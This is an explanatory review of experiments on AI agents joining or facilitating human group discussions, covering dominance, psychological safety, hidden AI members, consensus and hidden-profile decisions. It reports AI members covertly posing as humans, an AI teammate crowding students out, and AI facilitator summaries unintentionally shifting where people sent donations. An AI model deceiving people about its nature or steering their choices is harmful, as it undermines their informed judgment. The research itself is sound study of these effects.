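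In another task, scheduling urgent patients at a fully booked clinic, better instructions raised a team's success rate above a single agent's. The single agent succeeded with 84.3% of patients. A team of Opus 5 agents succeeded with 70.5% at first and 95.3% after the researchers told them, among other things, to book the patient instead of suggesting alternatives. These results apply less directly to a group with one shared goal, because the agents worked for users with competing needs.

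AI teams do much better than human teams on creative work. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 4,541 ideas from AI teams with 341 ideas from 114 human teams, on problems such as plastic waste and employee turnover. Five people rated every idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing its source, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings to score creativity. AI teams averaged 0.297 and human teams 0.151, a difference of 1.5 standard deviations. The AI teams' ideas were much more novel and about equally useful.

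Most of this lead came from the AI models themselves, not from teamwork. A single agent scored between 0.253 and 0.306, depending on the model. The best way of organizing a team raised those scores to between 0.298 and 0.345, a gain that accounts for only a fifth to a third of the lead over human teams. Even this may overstate the benefit of teamwork, because the researchers compared the single agents with the most successful of several ways of organizing the discussion. GPT-4.1 agents that pooled their ideas without discussion scored 0.212, lower than a single GPT-4.1 agent.

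Hu and colleagues didn't test mixed teams. With a lead this large, people on such a team would have to contribute something other than more ideas of the same kind, such as knowledge of the company or better judgment about which idea to pick. At Procter & Gamble, people using AI were worse at picking their best idea than pairs without it.

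## What does an AI member do to the conversation between the people?

If equal turn-taking and social sensitivity make groups smarter, a talkative AI should harm a mixed group by crowding people out, and an attentive one should help. Several experiments have recorded how people talk to one another when an AI member is present.

### An AI that talked more than anyone

*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, published by Nia Nixon and colleagues in July 2026, describes an experiment with a very talkative AI. About 80 undergraduates spent 18 minutes in a text chat deciding whether to send a rescue team up a mountain in a worsening storm to save a stranded climber. Midway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen groups had three students, and the other 16 had two students and an AI. The AI ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and played a peer called "Clever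 Lamarr".

According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), the AI was the most talkative member of all 16 groups it joined. Its messages carried less new information and less meaning per turn than the students'. The researchers used software that compares the content of each message with what the same person and the others wrote earlier. Students in groups with the AI scored about a third lower than those in human-only groups on responding to others' ideas (0.065 versus 0.098) and on having their own ideas taken up (0.068 versus 0.099).

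The students in groups with the AI also scored lower on participation. This kind of software usually measures participation relative to an equal share of the group's talk, so a very talkative member, human or AI, automatically lowers everyone else's score.

In a survey afterward, students in groups with the AI felt that members shared influence less equally, and they reported a weaker sense of belonging (4.58, compared with 5.27 in groups without it). The difference in belonging was borderline statistically significant. Students also felt less valued in groups where the AI took up more of the conversation (correlation −0.52), but with only 16 groups, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.8.

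At least three things could explain why the students responded less to one another: one member was an AI, that member talked constantly and added little, or the group had two people instead of three. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed groups with a talkative person in the AI's place and groups of two people with no AI.

*A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026) also raises the problem of group size. Graffius, a consultant who promotes his own model of team development, adds that the researchers never varied how much the AI talked. They used a small model and limited its messages to 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words, which may be part of the reason it said so little of substance. But other models can dominate too. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same university, found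 that a GPT-4 teammate often became the main driver of the group's thinking.

The Irvine experiment can't show whether the groups with the AI made worse decisions. The rescue dilemma has no correct answer, and Graffius notes that the researchers had no strong measure of decision quality.

### AI members that talked about as much as a person

In Schumann and colleagues' baseball forecasting groups, where Scout took part openly as an AI, people sent 0.66 messages per minute whether or not Scout was there. Scout sent 0.59. Schumann and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment in which some groups picking a fantasy baseball team could ask an "Infobot" questions. People in those groups contributed more evenly than people in groups without it (p = 0.039).

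*Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) reports similar results for hidden AI members. People sent a median of 10 messages in human-only groups, 12 in groups with an AI that supported others' ideas and 11 in groups with an AI that disagreed with them. The spread of participation was almost the same in all three.

How much the AI talked may explain why people went quiet in Irvine but not in these groups. Schumann and colleagues designed Scout to speak about as often as a person. But the experiments also differed in the task, the AI model and the participants, so the comparison is only suggestive. Message counts would also not capture much of what Nixon and colleagues found, since people can write as many messages as before and still pay less attention to each other's.

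What a machine says can matter as much as how often it speaks. In 2020, Margaret Traeger, Nicholas Christakis and others published an experiment in which 51 groups of three people each played 30 rounds of a cooperative game with a small robot. The robot made vulnerable remarks in some groups, such as admitting a mistake, and made neutral remarks or said nothing in others. People in the groups with the vulnerable robot talked considerably more with one another and shared the conversation somewhat more equally. People may find it easier to speak up after hearing a teammate admit a mistake. The robot followed a script, so the result doesn't depend on how capable the AI is.

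An AI member can also change what people talk about. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) reports that teams were more likely to discuss a part of the task just after the AI had mentioned it. This could help a group that has overlooked something, or distract one that is already focused on the right part.

### Counting turns when one speaker is an AI

Whether turn-taking in a mixed group looks even depends on whether the researcher counts the AI's turns. The standard deviation that Woolley and colleagues used in 2010 also tends to grow as a conversation gets longer. A version that adjusts for the amount of talk and the number of speakers is:

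equality = 1 − (standard deviation / mean) / √(n − 1)

n is the number of speakers counted, and the square root is the largest possible ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. Equality is therefore 1 when everyone takes the same number of turns and 0 when one speaker takes them all.

Suppose that two groups, each with three people and an AI member, both take 100 turns:

| | People's turns | AI's turns | Equality, people only | Equality, all members |
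|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 18, 18, 18 | 46 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Group B | 35, 25, 15 | 25 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

Turn-taking is more even in Group A if the researcher counts only the people, but more even in Group B if the researcher also counts the AI members. If even turn-taking raises c, the two methods give opposite predictions about which group will do better.

Counting the AI's turns can also make turn-taking look more equal when the conversation between the people hasn't changed. Suppose three people take 30, 20 and 10 turns, which gives an equality score of 0.71. If an AI member joins and takes 20 turns, and the people take the same turns as before, equality across all four members rises to 0.80.

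The people-only figure seems more useful for testing whether an AI member crowds people out, but it doesn't measure how much the people say in total. The people in Group A take equal numbers of turns, but together they take only 54 of the 100 turns, compared with 75 in Group B.

### Supportive and contrarian members

Researchers at Monash University and Tsinghua University tested whether an AI's manner affects the group. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration*, 905 people worked in 572 groups of three, some with one or two hidden AI members and others with none. A supportive AI encouraged people and looked for agreement. A contrarian AI questioned assumptions and argued against the emerging consensus. Each AI checked the chat about every 25 seconds and posted half the time, or about 12 messages in a ten-minute discussion, with no more than three in a row.

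Each group did one of three tasks: ranking items by their usefulness for surviving a winter crash landing, deciding whom a self-driving car should protect, or inventing a movie plot. People did the task alone before and after the discussion, so the researchers could see how much each person improved.

The contrarian AI lowered psychological safety, the feeling that one can take a risk or admit a mistake without being punished. In groups of two people and one contrarian AI, safety was 0.67 standard deviations lower than in human-only groups. The supportive AI had no clear effect on it. Two raters who didn't know which groups had an AI scored discussions with the supportive AI 0.59 standard deviations higher than those in human-only groups, and discussions with the contrarian AI 0.86 lower.

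These estimates probably describe only one of the three tasks, most likely the movie plot, because the statistical model appears to use one task as its baseline. The ratings of discussion quality covered the whole chat, including what the AI wrote, so an encouraging AI that builds on others' ideas could raise the score without changing what the people said. The researchers also excluded 67 people who wrote only a few, very short messages. If an AI member discouraged some of them from talking, the results understate the harm.

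Despite the worse atmosphere, the contrarian AI seems to have helped with the survival ranking, the only task with a correct answer. People who had discussed it with another person and a contrarian AI improved by 0.85 standard deviations more than people from human-only groups (plausible range 0.50 to 1.19). For people who had discussed it with two supportive AIs, the advantage over human-only groups was 0.62. Neither kind of AI clearly affected individual performance on the other two tasks.

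The exercise was adapted from one published in 1987, so the expert ranking was probably in the AI's training data, and that alone may explain why the AI helped with the ranking. But the supportive AI had the same information and didn't clearly help groups of two people. Perhaps people reconsidered their rankings only when someone disagreed with them.

*Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human–AI Collaboration* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at how the conversation changed. In the study, 224 university students in 97 groups outlined a science-fiction movie in a ten-minute chat. Thirty groups had three students, and the rest had two students and either a supportive or a contrarian AI based on a GPT-5 model. Coders sorted all 2,879 messages by purpose, such as proposing an idea, agreeing, challenging or combining ideas.

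In 38% of the groups with a contrarian AI, someone proposed an idea, someone challenged it and someone later combined several ideas into one proposal. This happened in 13% of human-only groups. Jin and colleagues call the sequence "productive friction". But the AI wrote most of the challenges itself, so the sequence would have become more common even if the students had behaved no differently. After a challenge, human-only groups were more likely than groups with a contrarian AI to go straight back to proposing ideas.

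Students wrote a short plot alone before and after the discussion, and software scored how wide a range of meanings each plot combined. The contrarian AI didn't raise these scores, and it lowered students' satisfaction and psychological safety.

Neither Monash experiment directly tests whether a socially sensitive AI makes a group smarter. The supportive AI was told to encourage people, which is different from noticing that a quiet member disagrees or knows something useful. The results show that an AI can make a discussion more pleasant without improving the work. An AI may also be able to improve the work while making the discussion less pleasant.

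### Hidden and disclosed AI members

People in both Monash experiments believed that all their teammates were human, or at least had not been told otherwise. In the larger one, people recognized fewer than a third of the AI members and labeled 27.6% of their human teammates as AI, so they could hardly tell the difference. In the smaller one, students identified 25.5% of the supportive AIs and 31.6% of the contrarian ones. The effects on atmosphere therefore don't depend on people knowing that a member is an AI. In the larger experiment, these effects remained after the researchers adjusted for how well each person could tell AI teammates from human ones.

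Knowing that a partner is an AI may still change how people treat what it says. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, a study of how groups develop shared descriptions, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) told participants that any partner might be an AI. Afterward, participants saw some of their partners' descriptions, guessed who had written each one, and said whether they would adopt it. They were less willing to adopt descriptions they attributed to an AI, by 0.46 points on a five-point scale. But they may have attributed some descriptions to an AI because they didn't like them.

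Telling people which member is an AI might protect their relationships with each other. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* reports that teams' language suggested the strongest cohesion when the AI was unhelpful and sounded robotic, and low cohesion when an unhelpful AI sounded human. The researchers think people could easily treat the robotic voice as an outsider. If so, a hidden AI that behaves badly could do more social damage than an obvious one, because people would blame a colleague.

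The Monash groups and the forecasting groups differed in much more than disclosure, so comparing them can't show how much disclosure matters. To measure that, a researcher would need to put the same AI into many groups and tell only half of them that it was an AI.

### When AI members make up much of the group

Chen and colleagues varied the share of AI members in sessions of 24 participants. In each of 40 rounds, participants paired up at random and each wrote one sentence describing the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces. They then saw their partner's sentence and earned more if the two sentences were similar in meaning. The researchers measured consensus by how similar all 24 descriptions were in the final round:

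| Share of AI members | People | AI members | Strength of consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.73 |

A few AI members slightly strengthened consensus, a moderate number weakened it, and a large majority restored it. Chen and colleagues explain this by who adapted to whom. When there were three AI members, they seemed to move toward the people's way of describing the figure, though three are too few to be sure. When AI members made up a third or more of the group, people moved further toward the AI members' descriptions than the AI members moved toward theirs. The AI members were all copies of one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B, so they described the figure similarly from the start and changed less over the rounds.

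Judging by the number of people at each AI share, the researchers seem to have run only one session per share. A quirk of one session, such as an early description that happened to catch on, could therefore look like an effect of the AI share. The reported p-values don't solve this problem, because people in the same session influenced one another. When Chen and colleagues repeated the 33.3% session with a smaller version of the model, consensus was 0.73 instead of 0.53. The dip in consensus at 33.3% may depend on the model, or sessions may vary a lot.

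The content of the consensus changed more. Groups with 12.5% AI members mostly compared the figure to something real, such as a sitting rabbit, while the group with 75% AI members listed triangles and squares. On a scale from 0 to 1 for the use of such comparisons, they scored 0.80 and 0.05, respectively. The six people in the 75% session also agreed less with the final description than people in the 12.5% session did, although both groups reached almost equally strong consensus.

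This game also shows a limit of turn-taking as a measure of influence. Everyone wrote one sentence per round, so turn-taking was equal by design, whether or not the researcher counted the AI members. The AI members could still pull the group toward their own way of describing the figure.

### Does the change in conversation affect performance?

None of these experiments shows that a change in how people talked changed how well their group performed. The Irvine researchers found the largest change in conversation but had no strong measure of the decision. The researchers in the larger Monash experiment tested whether the AI's language explained its effects on psychological safety and discussion quality, but didn't do the same for performance.

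*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) comes closest to linking changes in conversation to team performance. The teams had to coordinate several pilot roles, and in some teams an AI replaced the person in charge of thrust. Teams with the AI communicated less often and more briefly than human-only teams, and they performed worse. When the task got harder, the human-only teams talked more and the teams with the AI talked less. But the researchers say only that less communication "may contribute" to the lower performance. The AI may also have been a worse pilot, or people may have talked less because the team was already failing.

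The forecasting experiment suggests that a group's performance can change even when its people talk the same amount. Groups with Scout were better at picking winners, although people sent no more messages than before. The simplest explanation is that Scout supplied useful facts.

A better test would give the same AI member to many groups and randomly vary how often it speaks. The task should be a hidden profile in which the people have facts that the AI doesn't. Some groups should have a person in place of the AI. If people shared fewer facts and chose wrongly more often with the talkative AI than with the quiet one, that would be direct evidence that crowding people out of the conversation makes a group less intelligent.

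## Does an AI that steers the discussion help more than one that joins it?

An AI can act as a facilitator, steering a group's discussion without contributing ideas or arguing for an answer, for example by summarizing what people have said or asking a quiet member for an opinion. In Steiner's terms, an AI member with useful knowledge can raise the group's potential, while a facilitator that knows nothing about the problem can only reduce process loss. The clearest tests of AI facilitators use hidden profiles, because these problems have a right answer that people can find only by pooling what they know.

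### Why groups fail at hidden profiles

Suppose three people on a hiring panel have to choose between two candidates, Lee and Park, and every point in a candidate's favor counts equally. All three know that Park has strong references, a relevant degree and ten years' experience, and that Lee interviewed well. Only the first panelist knows that Lee ran a larger team, only the second knows that Lee won a major client, and only the third knows that Lee already uses the company's software.

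| | Points for Lee | Points for Park |
|---|---|---|
| What everyone knows | 1 | 3 |
| What each person knows before the discussion | 2 | 3 |
| What the three know together | 4 | 3 |

Lee is the better candidate, but all three people start out preferring Park. If one of them shares their private fact about Lee, the other two see a tie. All three will see that Lee is ahead only if each of them shares their fact.

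A group is unlikely to bring up all its private facts, partly because anyone can mention a shared fact but only one person can mention a private one. Suppose three people each know one private fact, and each person mentions any fact they know with probability 0.5. A fact that all three know then comes up with probability 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%, and a private fact with probability 50%. All three private facts come up in only one discussion in eight.

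*Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010) describes further obstacles. When someone mentions a shared fact, others can confirm it, which makes it seem more accurate and relevant. Groups also tend to negotiate over the options members already prefer, and in a hidden profile hardly anyone starts out preferring the best one.

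Groups may fail even after hearing every fact, because people look harder for weaknesses in facts that contradict their first preference. Faulmüller and colleagues estimate that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason alone, even if they exchanged all the relevant facts and coordinated perfectly.

A group therefore has to pool its facts by bringing them into the conversation, then integrate them by letting them change its decision. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow et al., 2021) cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies in which the extent of pooling correlated with decision quality at 0.56. It also describes an experiment in which 40% of groups that exchanged facts before preferences found the best option, compared with 7% of groups that started with preferences. A facilitator could make sure that groups exchange facts first.

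Motivation doesn't seem to be the main problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) paid people for choosing the best candidate, but groups still chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

### More facts, but no better decisions

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, ran a hidden-profile experiment at Microsoft Research with 1,475 people in 281 groups. Groups of five had ten minutes in a text chat to choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. With each good fact scored as +1 and each bad one as −1, the best city, Eldoron, had 6 points and its closest rival, Myloria, had 2. But each person saw only some of the 30 facts, and those always made Myloria look best.

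Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message at the start asking everyone to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o, with no information about the cities. Both kinds had instructions to make sure everyone spoke and to keep track of pros and cons. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

| Kind of help | Every member added a new fact | Eldoron ahead on the facts mentioned | Group chose Eldoron |
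|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| One message | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 63% | 23% |

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups with no help, a gain of 0.61 standard deviations, while sending about as many messages. The most active members contributed no more than in other groups, so the gain seems to have come from people who would otherwise have added nothing, probably because GPT-4o called on them more often. It addressed someone directly in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators, who were ordinary participants rather than trained professionals.

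Decisions didn't improve. The differences in how often groups chose Eldoron could all be due to chance. Compared with no help, GPT-4o's true effect was probably between 23 points worse and 6 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely.

The table shows problems with both pooling and integrating facts. Eldoron was ahead on the facts mentioned in 63% of groups with GPT-4o and 60% of groups with no help, so the extra facts hardly changed the balance of evidence. At least 40% of the groups with GPT-4o chose another city even though Eldoron was ahead. Points in favor of Myloria were nearly twice as strongly related to the choice between the two cities as points in favor of Eldoron. We would expect this if people gave more weight to facts that supported their first preference, though the experiment can't establish that.

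GPT-4o's messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the human facilitators. People rated it better than the human facilitators at drawing out and summarizing information, but also more distracting. Some said it rushed them or singled them out.

### A private facilitator or a shared one

A November 2026 experiment had a better result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. Everyone could see four of each candidate's ten ratings, and each group member privately held two more. The best candidate had four "exceptional" ratings and the others had three each.

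Some groups had no facilitator, some had one that posted to the whole group, and in the rest each person had a facilitator that messaged only them. A private facilitator is closer to a tool than to a group member. In both versions, OpenAI's GPT-5 rated after new messages, out of 100, how useful it would be to summarize the discussion, prompt a quiet person or argue against an emerging consensus. It sent a message only if one of these ratings was above 70.

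Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (33%) agreed on the right candidate, about as many as would have by picking at random. With either kind of facilitator, 26 of 46 (57%) agreed on the right one. The true gain could plausibly be from about 4 to 44 percentage points.

Córdova and colleagues also worked out, for each person, whether the facts they had seen or heard by the end put the best candidate ahead. This makes it possible to look at pooling and integrating separately:

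| | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private facts about the best candidate that came out | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Groups in which the facts favored the best candidate for at least two people | 18 of 46 | 13 of 46 | 23 of 46 |
| Share of those groups that chose the best candidate | 9 of 18 (50%) | 11 of 13 (85%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| Share of the other groups that chose the best candidate | 6 of 28 (21%) | 15 of 33 (45%) | 10 of 23 (43%) |

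The shared facilitator was best at getting groups to pool facts. Groups with private facilitators didn't clearly share more facts than groups with no facilitator, but they were better at reaching the right choice from the facts they had. Córdova and colleagues suggest that a private message may lead someone to take seriously a fact that contradicts their first preference.

Integrating also explains most of the gain from the shared facilitator. If those groups had pooled as well as they did but had then been only as good at integrating as the groups without a facilitator, they would have chosen the best candidate

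0.50 × 50% + 0.50 × 21% ≈ 36%

of the time. So better pooling accounts for about 3 of the 24 points gained and better integrating for the other 21. This is a rough estimate from small numbers of groups, and groups that pool well may differ in other ways.

Some of the apparent improvement in integrating may just be more agreement. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three people voted for the best candidate, and the odds of a unanimous vote for any candidate were more than four times as high with a facilitator. If a group would have split two to one for the best candidate, a facilitator could make it count as correct just by getting the third person to go along.

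The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain why only one found better decisions:

- Córdova and colleagues told people to pick the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings. GPT-5's summaries listed how many each candidate had so far, so it did much of the integrating for them. In the city task, people had to judge for themselves how much each fact mattered.
- GPT-5 didn't know the ratings, but the instructions for the shared facilitator listed which person held private ratings on which topics. It knew whom to ask about a candidate's teaching, for example, which a facilitator in a real meeting often wouldn't.
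- Each person in the hiring task started with facts that favored a different candidate, so one of the three already had reason to prefer the best one. In the city task, everyone's facts favored the same wrong city. Nicholson and colleagues cite earlier work in which having a dissenter improved both the exchange of information and the decision.
- GPT-5 is a more capable model than GPT-4o, and it spoke when it judged that a message would help instead of on a timer.

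People also divided the words about as equally without a facilitator as with one, so more even participation can't explain why the groups with facilitators did better.

### When there is no right answer

A facilitator can unintentionally influence a decision. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three discuss how to divide real donations among charities. In the larger of their two experiments, 225 groups each held three five-minute discussions: one without a facilitator, one with an AI that mainly summarized, and one with an AI that looked for problems such as agreeing too early.

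Neither AI clearly brought people closer to agreement, but most groups agreed closely anyway, which left little room for improvement. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. However, they didn't take turns more evenly, and they sent slightly fewer messages (14 per discussion instead of 15).

The AI facilitators also changed where the money went. The share for one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotting AI and 3.8 points lower with the summarizing one. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the AI often repeated unusual proposals in its summaries, which made those proposals seem more legitimate. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it needs confirmation. Still, a summary is never entirely neutral, because writing one requires choosing what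 to include.

Facilitators can also dominate the conversation, as the AI teammate in the Irvine experiment did. In Parisi and colleagues' smaller experiment, which used only a basic prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 540 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote about 116.

A facilitator may be able to say much less without doing a worse job. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave an AI hundreds of discussions led by AI facilitators with hand-written instructions, along with people's ratings of them, and had it write its own rules for facilitating. With these rules, the facilitator took 25% fewer turns and used 29% fewer words than before. Groups were about as productive, and people felt more comfortable speaking and reported less friction. But the researchers compared new groups with groups from an earlier stage of the study instead of assigning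 groups at random, and every group had a facilitator.

### Conversational swarms and the "group IQ" of 128

In a conversational swarm, AI agents carry ideas between small groups of people, without steering the discussion or contributing ideas of their own. *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform called Thinkscape that divides about 35 people into seven chat rooms of five and puts an AI agent in each. Each agent picks out the main points of its room's conversation and passes them to agents in other rooms, which raise them in the conversation there. This is meant to let a large group deliberate together without dozens of people having to talk in one room.

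Rosenberg and colleagues gave swarms the Raven's matrix-puzzle test, with up to four minutes per question. The software estimated from the chat how strongly people supported each of the eight possible answers, and the answer with the most support became the group's answer. Swarms got 80.5% of the questions right. A separate set of 35 people who took the test alone averaged 45.7%, with a standard deviation of 18.6. On the usual IQ scale, where the average is 100 and a standard deviation is 15 points, the swarms' score is

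100 + 15 × (80.5 − 45.7) / 18.6 = 128

This figure compares a group of 35 with the average individual, and most groups that pool their answers will beat the average individual. Rosenberg and colleagues also tested a tougher baseline by simulating a vote. They randomly sorted the solo test-takers' answers into subgroups, took the most common answer in each, and then the most common across subgroups. The simulated vote scored 64.1%, or an IQ of 115, so more than half of the 28-point gain required no conversation or AI.

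An ordinary vote among all 35 people would probably have scored higher still, because voting in two stages ignores how large each subgroup's majority was.

A swarm's best member would be an even more demanding baseline. None of the 35 solo test-takers scored as high as the average swarm, which favors the swarms. But if scores follow the bell curve that Rosenberg and colleagues used, the best of 35 people should have an IQ of about 132 on average. The people in the swarms never took the test alone, so nobody knows whether the swarms beat their own best members.

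It is also unclear how much the AI agents contributed, because the 13-point gap between the simulated vote and the swarms includes any benefit from talking in groups of five. To separate the two effects, Rosenberg and colleagues would have needed to test groups that talked in the same small rooms without agents carrying ideas between them. They also don't report how many swarms took the test.

Three of the four researchers worked at Unanimous AI, the company behind both Thinkscape and Scout. The same team found a much smaller advantage in *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (2024), where swarms of 25 to 30 people picked fantasy football players over 11 weeks. The swarms did better than 66% of individuals, equivalent to an IQ of about 106 on the same scale. Luck matters much more in football than in matrix puzzles, so no method could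 have produced as large an advantage there.

### The same AI in both roles

Nobody appears to have compared an AI facilitator with an AI member that contributes ideas, using the same task with a right answer for both. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) came closest. Groups of four or five people spent ten minutes discussing whether health care should use AI. In some groups, after two, five and eight minutes, a bot called Alex raised an argument that nobody had mentioned. Among those groups, the researchers varied only how they presented Alex.

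In the larger experiment, with 2,611 people, these were the effects on the number of different arguments each person made, compared with groups without the bot:

| How Alex appeared | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Moderator | +0.23 |
| AI moderator | +0.15 |
| Ordinary participant | −0.01 |
| AI participant | +0.06 |

When Alex was not labeled as an AI, the moderator had a clearly larger effect than the participant, as in an earlier experiment with 1,786 people. When people knew that Alex was an AI, the difference between the two roles was smaller and could be due to chance. The moderator's messages also appeared in orange, so people may have noticed them more. Alex did the same thing in both roles, so the experiment tests the effect of the title, not the difference between steering a discussion and contributing to it.

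Which role helps more probably depends on who has the missing knowledge. Scout seems to have helped by supplying facts that the baseball fans lacked, and a facilitator without those facts couldn't have done that. On the hiring panel, only the three people know the private facts about Lee, so an AI member that has read just the shared file would count three points for Park and one for Lee and argue for the wrong candidate. A facilitator that asked each person what else they knew could bring out the right answer without knowing anything about either candidate. An AI member that had all the private facts too could work out by itself that Lee was better, and the panel would only have to believe it.
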